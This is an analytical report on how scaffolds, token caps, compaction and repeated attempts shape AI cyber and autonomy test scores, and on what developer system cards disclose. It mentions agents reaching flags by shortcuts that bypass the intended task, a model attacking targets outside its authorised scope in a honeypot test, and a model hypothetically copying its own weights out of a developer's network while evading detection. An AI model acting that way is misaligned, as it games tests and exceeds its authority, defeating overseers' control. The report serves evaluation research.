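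The team then gave the four scaffolds a shared workspace, a file in which each could leave findings for the others. Together they solved 19 tasks for $5,480, compared with 17 for $7,322 without communication. Sharing can't explain most of the improvement, because three of the five newly solved tasks the paper lists were solved by CAI, which neither read the workspace nor wrote to it.

The paper's tallies also conflict. Gaining five tasks and losing one would raise the total from 17 to 21, not 19. An appendix reports 19 tasks solved by CAI alone and 20 by Codex alone, while the main results report 7 and 15. The main results come from runs made after the team fixed its safeguards against cheating, so the higher numbers may be left over from earlier runs, but the paper doesn't explain them.

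Seven of the eight authors work for Alias Robotics, which also develops the software that combines the scaffolds. They published the poor result for their own CAI, but their conclusion that customers need a combination of scaffolds favors the company, so it should be independently replicated before readers rely on it. The authors deliberately chose a weaker model because a leading one would solve the easier tasks in any scaffold and hide the differences. They accept that stronger models may reduce these differences.

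Another weakness of flag counts is that agents can find a flag by a shortcut that bypasses the intended problem. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traced the steps behind each success on several benchmarks. Cybench had the lowest share of genuine solutions, with a median of 62% across six models. A scaffold could therefore raise a Cybench score by helping agents find more shortcuts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts by deleting stray copies of the flag and blocking access to the file that listed the answers.

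### Claims from security vendors

XBOW sells automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a customer's systems to find their weaknesses. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, August 2025) claimed that the company's platform got much better hacking performance from GPT-5 than OpenAI's own tests had. OpenAI had found GPT-5 about as good as its earlier model o3 on CTF tasks and unable to complete any of its cyber-range scenarios unaided.

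XBOW's platform gives the model security tools designed for language models, assigns different kinds of weakness to specialised agents and uses a coordinator to direct the search. With GPT-5 it passed 79% of the company's internal benchmark, up from 55% with the previous engine, which combined a Claude Sonnet and a Gemini model. On real systems it found exploitable weaknesses in nearly twice as many targets in the same time. The median number of steps to produce a working exploit fell from 24 to 17.

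None of these figures measures what the platform added. Write S(m, s) for the score of model *m* in scaffold *s*. The effect of the platform on GPT-5 would be

S(GPT-5, platform) − S(GPT-5, simple loop).

XBOW instead reported

S(GPT-5, platform) − S(previous engine, platform).

The second difference shows that GPT-5 performs better in XBOW's platform than earlier models did. To support the headline claim, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 in a simple loop on the same tasks.

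The post contains a weaker hint that the scaffold matters. De Moor and Ziegler say they got little benefit from o3, which OpenAI rated level with GPT-5, so o3 apparently did much worse than GPT-5 in the platform. The platform may therefore favour abilities that OpenAI's tests didn't reward, such as writing long and correct sequences of shell commands. But XBOW gives no score for o3, and the differences between its tasks and OpenAI's could alone explain the change in ranking. OpenAI had warned that its results were probably lower bounds and that better scaffolding could raise them substantially.

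The security company depthfirst published a more informative account of its work on CyberGym, a benchmark of about 1,500 real software flaws. The agent receives a description of a known flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* reports a success rate of about 53%, compared with about 28% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company tuned its agent on 50 tasks and gives the score after each change:

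| Stage | Success on the 50 tuning tasks |
|---|---|
| Basic agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 22% |
| Basic agent with GPT-5 | 30% |
| Prompt explains how the test runs the program | almost 38% |
| Agent can alter the program to observe it running | about 41% |
| A separate agent prepares those observations | 48% |
| Main agent can hand small jobs to helpers | about 51% |

The change of model accounts for eight points at the start. If GPT-5 remained the main model afterwards, the other changes added about 21 points, but not all of them were changes to the scaffold. In the standard benchmark, the program is on a separate server and the agent sees only the result of each try. depthfirst put the agent in the same environment as the program and let it rebuild the program, which made the test easier. The company concedes that its score isn't directly comparable with those of more generic agents.

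The individual steps are also uncertain. On 50 tasks, a score near 40% has a standard error of seven points, which is as large as most of the steps. The overall result of 53% is more reliable because it comes from about 1,320 tasks that the company had not used for tuning. It is also close to the final tuning score, so there is little sign that the agent merely fitted the 50 examples.

When an input failed, the basic agent often concluded that the test was broken and stopped looking. The prompt explained that the right input would make the program crash, so the agent kept trying and its score rose by eight points. Stopping early is a clear example of what METR calls a spurious failure, and any evaluator could have prevented it without specialised security software.

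Soon after the experiment, Anthropic reported 50% on CyberGym for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, which closed most of the gap. depthfirst argues that gains from models and scaffolds add up, so its system would do better still with the newer model. That may be true, but the company hadn't tested the combination. According to depthfirst, Anthropic credited "more effective scaffolding" for Sonnet 4.5's lead over the roughly 20% that the benchmark's creators had recorded with earlier models. So at least one developer has tuned a scaffold for a cyber test, although not necessarily as much as for its coding scores.

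### The need for special cyber tools in 2026

By 2026 a simple scaffold was enough for the strongest models to complete almost everything in UK AISI's main set of cyber tasks. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, estimates how long a task can take a human expert before a model's success rate drops below 80%. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, was 16 minutes. Six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

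The institute says its simple scaffold and token limit both lead it to underestimate what models can do, but it keeps them so that results stay comparable over time. Sonnet 4.5's score left plenty of room for a better scaffold to improve it, but Mythos Preview's left almost none, so these tasks can no longer show whether specialized cyber tools help the best models.

UK AISI has two cyber ranges, both modelled on small, undefended company networks in which the attacker already has a foothold. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. It also completed the other range in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. The institute compares models and token budgets on these ranges but not scaffolds, so the improvement over the earlier version of Mythos Preview is better evidence about training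 than about tools.

The general skills behind these results probably reduce the need for special tools. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's suggestion that cyber ability may be emerging as a by-product of progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, a model that can plan, run programs and learn from errors in a coding project can do much of the same work in a CTF. Claude Code and Codex performed strongly in the five-scaffold study, which is consistent with this.

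Some teams now train cyber expertise into the model and use a general scaffold. *Feyospace-v1* (September 2026) trains models for cyber work and tests them in Claude Code. The only special arrangements are long time limits, no turn limit and automatic compression of the context when it is 90% full. The project tests open models in the same scaffold but takes closed models' scores from their developers, so comparisons between the two groups mix differences between models with differences between scaffolds.

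Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, still runs several scaffolds on its hardest tasks. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on the company's hard tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. It attributes the rise to better reasoning, better training data and changes to scaffolds and tools, but does not separate their effects. *FrontierCyber* describes a harder benchmark that Irregular built after models began to max out established ones. Its tasks use real systems with their normal defences and no planted flaws.

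Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a 2026 evaluation done with OpenAI, reports only the success rate of the best-performing scaffold. The model solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber tasks. Reporting the best of several scaffolds gives some protection against one that suits the model badly, but choosing the highest of several noisy scores also inflates the result slightly. With just over nine in ten tasks unsolved, a better scaffold could still make a large difference. The report doesn't show how far behind the other scaffolds were, or whether the best one was a specialised cyber agent or a plain loop.

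## Token budgets and repeated attempts in dangerous-capability tests

An evaluator can raise a cyber score by letting the agent run longer, without redesigning the scaffold. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt on AISI's main set of cyber tasks lengthened the best models' estimated time horizon from about two hours to 14. A low score from a minimal scaffold may therefore be due to the token limit rather than the scaffold's design. The two effects are hard to separate completely because the scaffold affects how much an agent gets done with a given budget.

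### How a cap turns unfinished runs into failures

Evaluators limit an agent's turns, tokens, time or spending to keep tests affordable. When the agent reaches the limit, the scaffold stops it and the scorer records a failure, even if the agent was one command away from the flag. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, describe this with a simple curve. If run *i* first succeeds after κᵢ tokens, its score at a budget of *t* tokens is

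Sᵢ(t) = 1 if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

Averaging over all runs gives the success rate the evaluator would have reported at each budget. If the average is still rising at the cap, the reported score is a lower bound.

A tight token cap tends to cut off the longest tasks first, and a time horizon depends heavily on those tasks. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks and compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each task with the time a skilled person would take. The token count rose roughly as the human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. There was a lot of variation around this trend.

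Many failed runs end before they reach the cap. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five non-cyber benchmarks, all in one ReAct scaffold that let a model submit up to 999 answers. The scaffold ended a run early if another model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent. When the agents got no feedback on their answers, 34.5% of runs on Terminal-Bench 2 used up their ten million tokens, but only 7.9% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro used up their thirty million. In the other runs, the model had started repeating itself. A larger budget would not have helped those runs unless the scaffold had also prompted the model to try something new.

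### Compaction

An agent can't use a budget of fifty million tokens if its context fills up first. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens and the context holds 200,000. The context is full after 100 steps, by which point the model has processed about ten million tokens, because every call resends the history. Unless the agent has a way to free some space, the run ends there, and raising the budget from ten to fifty million tokens has no effect.

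Compaction frees space in the context. When the context reaches a set size, the scaffold has the model summarise its work, discards the history and continues from the summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered this at 130,000 tokens. In the example, the agent would reach that size every 65 steps, processing about 4.3 million tokens each time. Fifty million tokens would then cover roughly 750 steps, ignoring the length of the summaries.

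*Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) compares one agent with compaction off and on, using a small model with a context of about 49,000 tokens. On 60 long coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 27 without compaction and 35 with it. It solved 11 tasks only with compaction and 3 only without. If compaction had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. A model with a larger context would probably gain less on tasks of this length, because it would fill its context less often.

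When and how a scaffold compacts matters for some models and not for others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied both while keeping the rest of the scaffold fixed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on *PaperBench* with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with compaction at 260,000 or more. The timing made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not hurt the other two. These results come from three of the benchmark's 20 papers, with two runs per setting, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

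Compaction also removed instructions. On ProgramBench, which asks agents to rebuild software, the task prompt has three rules against cheating. On average, about one was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. Compaction affected scores less because the agents' work was saved in files they could reread. It may do more harm in a cyber range, where an agent loses a password that appears once on the screen unless it saves the password or includes it in the summary. The same is true of an instruction to leave certain machines alone.

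### Larger budgets in cyber tests

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes a joint study with Irregular. Each organisation ran some of its private cyber tasks with unusually large budgets. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction, while Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns and used a method similar to compaction.

Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the institute's limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 on easier tasks to $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. A single long run is therefore cheap, but a reliable estimate requires many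 tasks and several runs of each.

The study compared models in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model. The institute could not separate the contributions of model and scaffold precisely, and it had too few runs to measure the success rates accurately. To illustrate how a result could cross a risk threshold, it gave the hypothetical example of a model with 5% success at two million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million.

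McFadyen and colleagues found that raising token budgets beyond the usual limits improved scores much less on coding benchmarks. Raising the SWE-Bench Pro budget from 16 million tokens, the top of the usual range, to 30 million added 0.3 points, and raising the Terminal-Bench 2 budget from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points. But all ten models they examined on UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. They counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens, so some of the remaining gains may be small.

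The coding limits were already generous, which helps explain the contrast. UK AISI's standard cyber limit of 2.5 million tokens is less than a sixth of the 16 million that some published SWE-Bench Pro tests allow. An evaluator could use the same ReAct loop in both domains and still give the cyber agent a much smaller chance to finish. Readers often can't check for this because many sources don't report their limits. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that report scores on their five non-cyber benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no turn limit.

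### Converting a scaffold gain into tokens

In the institute's study, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. If *b* is that number, the success rate at a budget of *B* tokens is

S(B) = a + b·log₂B.

UK AISI's improved cyber scaffold, described in the previous section, needed about 13% of the old one's tokens to reach the same success rate. If that ratio held at every success rate, the new scaffold with a budget of *B* would perform like the old one with B/0.13. Its advantage would be

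b·log₂(1/0.13) ≈ 2.9b,

or about 2.9 doublings of the budget. The old scaffold could match the new one's result at 2.5 million tokens by using about 19 million.

Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is about 4.3 doublings (log₂20). On these assumptions, the larger budget would raise the score about one and a half times as much as two weeks of scaffold work. An evaluator could do both, and the gains would add up until the curve flattened. But the institute measured the 13% at only one success rate, and its ratio could be quite different for harder tasks.

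The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released in the year before July 2026, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The 14-hour estimate deserves some caution. The longest task in the set was 12 hours as of May, so the estimate is an extrapolation unless AISI had added longer tasks by July. In May, AISI reported that success rates without the smaller cap were too high to calculate a horizon. The July analysis used a different statistical fit.

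### Results from the cyber ranges

UK AISI's 32-step range, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that the first version it tested completed the range in three of ten attempts at 100 million tokens and averaged 22 steps. The model's progress was still rising at the token limit. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

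More tokens did not help every model. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's progress levelled off within the 100-million-token budget, probably because it lacked the skill to go further. The newer version of Mythos Preview also levelled off, but after completing most of the steps. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model is stuck or that it has little left to gain.

In December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

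GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A cap of 50 million tokens would have turned at least half of its twelve successes into failures. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

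A faulty router setting made these runs easier than UK AISI had intended by letting the models reach protected internal systems from the start. The institute had also disabled the models' safeguards. It noted that better scaffolding or a larger budget could improve the results further.

### Cost per success

Irregular proposed choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget, almost every run fails, so each success is expensive. With a very large one, the evaluator pays for long runs in which the agent made a fatal mistake early. On difficult tasks, both organisations found that cost per success fell and then rose as they raised the budget.

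The following invented example shows why. An agent makes 100 attempts at one task, and tokens cost $1 per million. Each run stops when it succeeds or reaches the cap. For simplicity, each success comes halfway between the cap in its row and the next lower cap.

| Cap per attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 1 | $498 | $498 |
| 10 million | 10 | $970 | $97 |
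| 20 million | 30 | $1,770 | $59 |
| 50 million | 40 | $3,720 | $93 |
| 100 million | 42 | $6,670 | $159 |

An attacker who wanted the cheapest success would stop each attempt at 20 million tokens and try again. Two attempts at that cap cost about $35 and, if they are independent, have a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²) of at least one success. One attempt at 50 million tokens costs about $37 and succeeds 40% of the time. An evaluator who wants to know how often a single run can succeed still needs the larger caps.

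If a more efficient scaffold achieved the same successes with 13% of the tokens, the cap with the lowest cost per success would fall from 20 million tokens to 2.6 million, and that cost would fall from $59 to about $8. A tight cap can also make a difference in efficiency look like a large difference in ability. With a fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens, an evaluator would measure almost 30% success with this scaffold and less than 1% with the old one.

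Token prices also vary between models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI estimated that a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, one Opus run costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. But DeepSeek's model made less progress in The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more attempts don't help if a model can't complete a necessary step.

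### When repeated attempts are a fair measure of risk

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, suits a risk test if an attacker can retry freely and recognise success. Someone searching for a flaw in a downloaded copy of a program can do both, because the owner never sees the failed attempts and running an exploit shows whether it works. Pass@1 understates the danger here. The first Mythos Preview version had a 30% success rate on The Last Ones. At that rate, three independent attempts would have a 66% chance of at least one success.

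That figure is very uncertain because it is based on only ten attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, which would put the chance of at least one success in three attempts between 19% and 96%.

Each attempt also needs enough tokens to finish. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. On Terminal-Bench 2, the average success rate rose from 65.7% with one run to 72.0% with ten, but splitting the budget helped only once the total reached five to ten million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten runs than with one. On The Last Ones, dividing 100 million tokens among ten attempts would leave each with ten million, well below the smallest budget at which any model has finished.

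Pass@k overstates an attacker's chance of success if the attacker can't tell which attempt worked. An attack plan can look convincing and still be wrong, so ten versions help little without a way to test them. The attacker would need a selector, as coding agents do, and the relevant score would be the success rate of the selected answer.

Failed attempts can also have consequences. They may lock an account, lead the owner to repair the flaw or alert a security team. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *d* of ending the attack for good. Even with unlimited retries, the chance of eventual success is only

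p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p = 0.3 and d = 0.5, this is 46%. If failures had no consequences, the attacker would eventually succeed.

The ranges don't measure *d*. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but nobody responding to it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the Zero Energy results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* scores evasion separately. It found a sharp increase in cyber capability but almost no change in evasion, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%.

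Detection is less effective against an attacker who has many possible targets. An attacker willing to break into any of a thousand similar companies can move on after each failure, so a success rate of 1% per company would still produce about ten break-ins. A model trying to copy its own weights out of a developer's network has only one target, and a single detected failure could end its access. The success rate on a first attempt, measured with a large token budget and with detection counted as failure, would be a better guide to that risk than pass@k.

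## What system cards disclose about the two kinds of test

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published the model's coding and cyber scores in one post and applied the same reporting rule to both. It named no scaffold for the coding scores and didn't say how much engineering time went into them. Readers who want to know whether developers work harder on launch scores than on dangerous-capability tests have to rely on less direct evidence, such as the agent's prompt, the model version, the number of attempts and who outside the company checked the result. In recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, some of this evidence suggests that developers do work harder on launch scores, and some suggests that they don't. It doesn't show how Google or xAI work.

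Developers usually split this information between two documents. A launch post presents the model to customers, while a system card reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's cards also state whether a model has reached the High or Critical level of its Preparedness Framework in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, or in AI self-improvement. The self-improvement category is the closest to the autonomy tests described earlier.

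### One launch post, two sets of scores

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post, the coding scores include 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 53.3% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1. The cyber scores include 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, which both test whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI discloses the following about the two groups:

| Item | Coding scores | Cyber scores |
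|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and tools | not stated | not stated in the main text |
| Prompt | similar to part of the Codex prompt, on FrontierCode only | not stated in the main text |
| Token budget | not stated | not stated in the main text |
| Attempts | not stated | one and four on SRE-Bench |
| Reasoning effort | highest-scoring setting | highest-scoring setting |
| Tuning | prompt "not optimized for the eval" on FrontierCode; otherwise not stated | not stated in the main text |
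| Model version | research environment or API | the same, without production safeguards on ExploitBench and ExploitGym |
| Outside testers | Artificial Analysis, for one index | outside experts, not named in the main text |

The rule on reasoning effort slightly inflates the scores of both groups, without favouring either. Suppose a model performs equally well at five effort settings, and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two months earlier, instead showed a curve across effort levels. A curve is more useful in a risk test, because readers can see whether the score is still rising at the highest setting.

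The FrontierCode prompt is the only sign of tuning in the coding tests. OpenAI gave Astra a message telling it to reuse existing utilities, avoid excessive test files and follow the project's conventions, much as Codex does. Astra scored 5.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the main set. The prompt may account for part of that gain, since the footnote about it mentions only Astra. But Astra still scored a fraction of a point below two Claude models, and OpenAI also published an outside coding index on which Astra trailed both. If OpenAI had been determined to win these comparisons by any means, it could have tuned harder or left them out.

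A prompt borrowed from a product still reflects a lot of earlier work, though. OpenAI improved Codex for its customers, and a coding benchmark can benefit from those improvements without further work. A cyber or self-replication test benefits much less unless the developer also has a product for that kind of task. The effort behind the two kinds of test could therefore be unequal even if nobody at the company spent an extra hour on the coding benchmark itself.

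The cyber results are more informative than the coding ones. On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out the logic of a compiled program without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The three extra attempts eliminated 93% of Astra's failures but only 29% of Sol's. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every task, four independent attempts would have solved about 96%. Most of Sol's failures must therefore have been on tasks it could rarely or never do, while Astra's were mostly on tasks it could usually do, a difference that a single score for each model would not have shown.

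### Which version of the model the testers used

For dangerous-capability tests, developers often use a version of the model that ordinary customers can't get. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses requests such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, so OpenAI ran the two exploit benchmarks without the model's production safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also covers models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and AISI warns that the results don't reflect performance in public deployment.

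Switching off safeguards does not remove any reluctance the model learned in training. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit software flaws. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks, including those Astra attempted without refusing. This implies that Astra refused some tasks, but that refusals don't explain the whole difference.

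GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, about six points more than Astra in the launch post. The gain in the previous generation was less than two points, from 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. If OpenAI used the same settings throughout, extra training raised the newer model's score more than half as much as two weeks of work on UK AISI's cyber scaffold raised scores there. An evaluation of the general model would not have measured that increase, however good its scaffold was.

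Anthropic uses different names for the tested model and the public one. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available, while Mythos goes only to approved users. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that Anthropic ran its safety tests for the 5.2 versions, released in November, on the model underlying both. Fable 5.2 blocks most cyber tasks, so its cyber score would largely measure its safeguards.

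Safeguards can complicate launch comparisons too. On a medical benchmark, OpenAI let Claude Opus 5 answer whenever Fable 5.1 refused, so Fable's listed score partly reflects Opus 5's answers. The choice of model version thus gives risk tests an advantage over launch scores, contrary to the allegation that developers neglect risk tests.

### When the same test advertises a model and measures its danger

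Developers can now use cyber tests both to advertise a model and to measure its danger, as they did earlier with SWE-bench Verified. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI lists cybersecurity among the fields in which Astra leads and cites the model's perfect ExploitBench score as an achievement. OpenAI also reports that the model's cyber capabilities meet the company's Critical threshold. Any elicitation that improved the advertised score would also have improved the safety evidence.

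The post also describes a "honeypot" version of ExploitGym, which OpenAI built to see whether a model would attack a target outside its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This version measures behaviour, so a scaffold that made the agent more persistent could raise the capability score and also expose more misconduct.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes both kinds of score. A blog post by harshitrathod (2026) reports that they were 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 100% on Cybench with single attempts. In 2024, the best agents in Cybench's own scaffold comparison solved 20% of the tasks with three attempts each. Because the newer Cybench score is perfect, neither a better scaffold nor more attempts could have raised it.

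Two scores for GPT-6 Astra show why missing set-up details can matter even when the model and type of test appear to be the same. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on an internal test built from flaws of the previous three months. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 53.5% on recent flaws in the Chrome browser and V8, the engine that runs Chrome's web code, while GPT-6 Astra scored 31.5% on the same test.

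GPT-6.2 Astra improved by 22 points if the baseline is 31.5%, but by 14.5 points if it is 39.0%. OpenAI may have changed the set of flaws, the version of the older model or the settings between the two baselines, and September's figure was the best at any effort level. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its comparison values for older models may come from later versions of those models. The 7.5-point difference between the baselines is substantial, nearly as large as the gain from UK AISI's redesigned cyber scaffold.

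### Product prompts and generic scaffolds

OpenAI used different kinds of scaffold for a headline score and a safety score in the same launch post. It reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning in unfamiliar environments, which it ran in a harness built around its own API. For this run, it changed two settings to match real-world use more closely, and it says the changes did not specifically target the benchmark. To compare misaligned behaviour during computer use, it used a generic harness based on tools that both OpenAI and Anthropic offer.

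OpenAI said it used the generic harness to compare companies' models fairly, although the choice looks like the alleged pattern. The harness also left out protections that Codex users normally have. On OpenAI's internal computer-use safety benchmark, adding one such protection, an automatic review of the agent's actions, lowered the failure rate from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. A bare scaffold therefore makes a model look more dangerous in this kind of test, though it can make a model look safer in a test of hacking ability.

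Safety staff also use product scaffolds. According to the Astra card, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks to look for misaligned behaviour, and Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measured the model's behaviour, not the limit of its abilities, but it shows that OpenAI doesn't use its work on Codex only for advertising.

Product scaffolds can also change faster than tests do. At Astra's launch, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier context after the context fills up. During a long cyber attack, an agent could use it to look up a detail that compaction had dropped. If an evaluator keeps using ordinary compaction after customers have something better, the test scaffold can fall behind without anyone intending it. But METR's experiments with Claude Code and Codex suggest that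 a product feature won't necessarily raise a test score.

### Autonomy tests inside the cards

OpenAI's self-improvement tests cover work that a coding product could plausibly help with. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the November card, lists five of them. In one, the model receives the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment and has to find the cause. In KernelGen 1P, it has to write a small program that performs a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip. In the NanoGPT test, it tries to shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy.

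The other two are PostTrainBench Lite, in which the model improves an existing language model within fixed limits on time and computing, and MLE-Bench Revised, in which it builds machine-learning models from competition data. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High threshold for self-improvement and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not.

A scaffold probably matters less for diagnosing an error from supplied logs than for running and revising many training experiments. METR has found that elicitation can also make a very large difference in kernel writing. Sol's result is therefore more likely than Astra's to be affected by weak elicitation. Astra would stay above the High threshold if a better scaffold raised its scores, but the same improvement could move Sol across it.

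The cards cover these subjects at length. Going by its table of contents, the GPT-5.6 card devotes about eleven pages each to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None of the GPT-5.6 models reached the High level for self-improvement. Eleven pages can contain many separate tests, so the length is some evidence against outright neglect, but it is a poor measure of how well anyone tuned the agents.

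OpenAI disclosed its effort on testing safeguards much more clearly. It used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. This figure doesn't show how hard OpenAI tried to elicit the model's skills, but a company that can publish it could also report the staff time or computing it used to improve a test scaffold.

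### Outside testers

Developers often bring in specialists for cyber tests. One of them, Irregular, tested both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Its FrontierCyber results for GPT-5.6 Sol used the best of several scaffolds. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all of Irregular's individual vulnerability research challenges, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved. Neither result involved a successful attack on a fully hardened target. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra left Irregular's 15 hardest challenges unsolved.

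These tests bear on OpenAI's claim in the GPT-5.6 card that its models could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets unaided. Showing that a model can't do something requires strong elicitation, so Irregular's use of several scaffolds makes the claim more credible. UK AISI later found that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, which is also consistent with the claim.

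According to Engadget, UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. The institute's scaffold experiment took two weeks, about a tenth as long. Much of the effort in a risk test thus goes into building a realistic target, which a comparison of scaffold tuning alone would miss. The institute still describes its results as minimum capabilities, because the models' novel behaviour suggested they could do more than it had recorded.

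METR disclosed more about its autonomy test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than most launch posts disclose about coding scores. It named the alternative scaffolds it tried and allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then. OpenAI's newer interface couldn't return several candidate replies to one request, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each action. Additional tokens beyond five million helped only modestly.

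METR also calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical composite that uses the best-performing agent on each task. It was about ten hours, almost four times GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's own. METR considers the figure heavily inflated by luck, since the best agent is chosen after the results are known, and it may count some cheating. The figure is still a rough ceiling on how much choosing among the tested agents could add.

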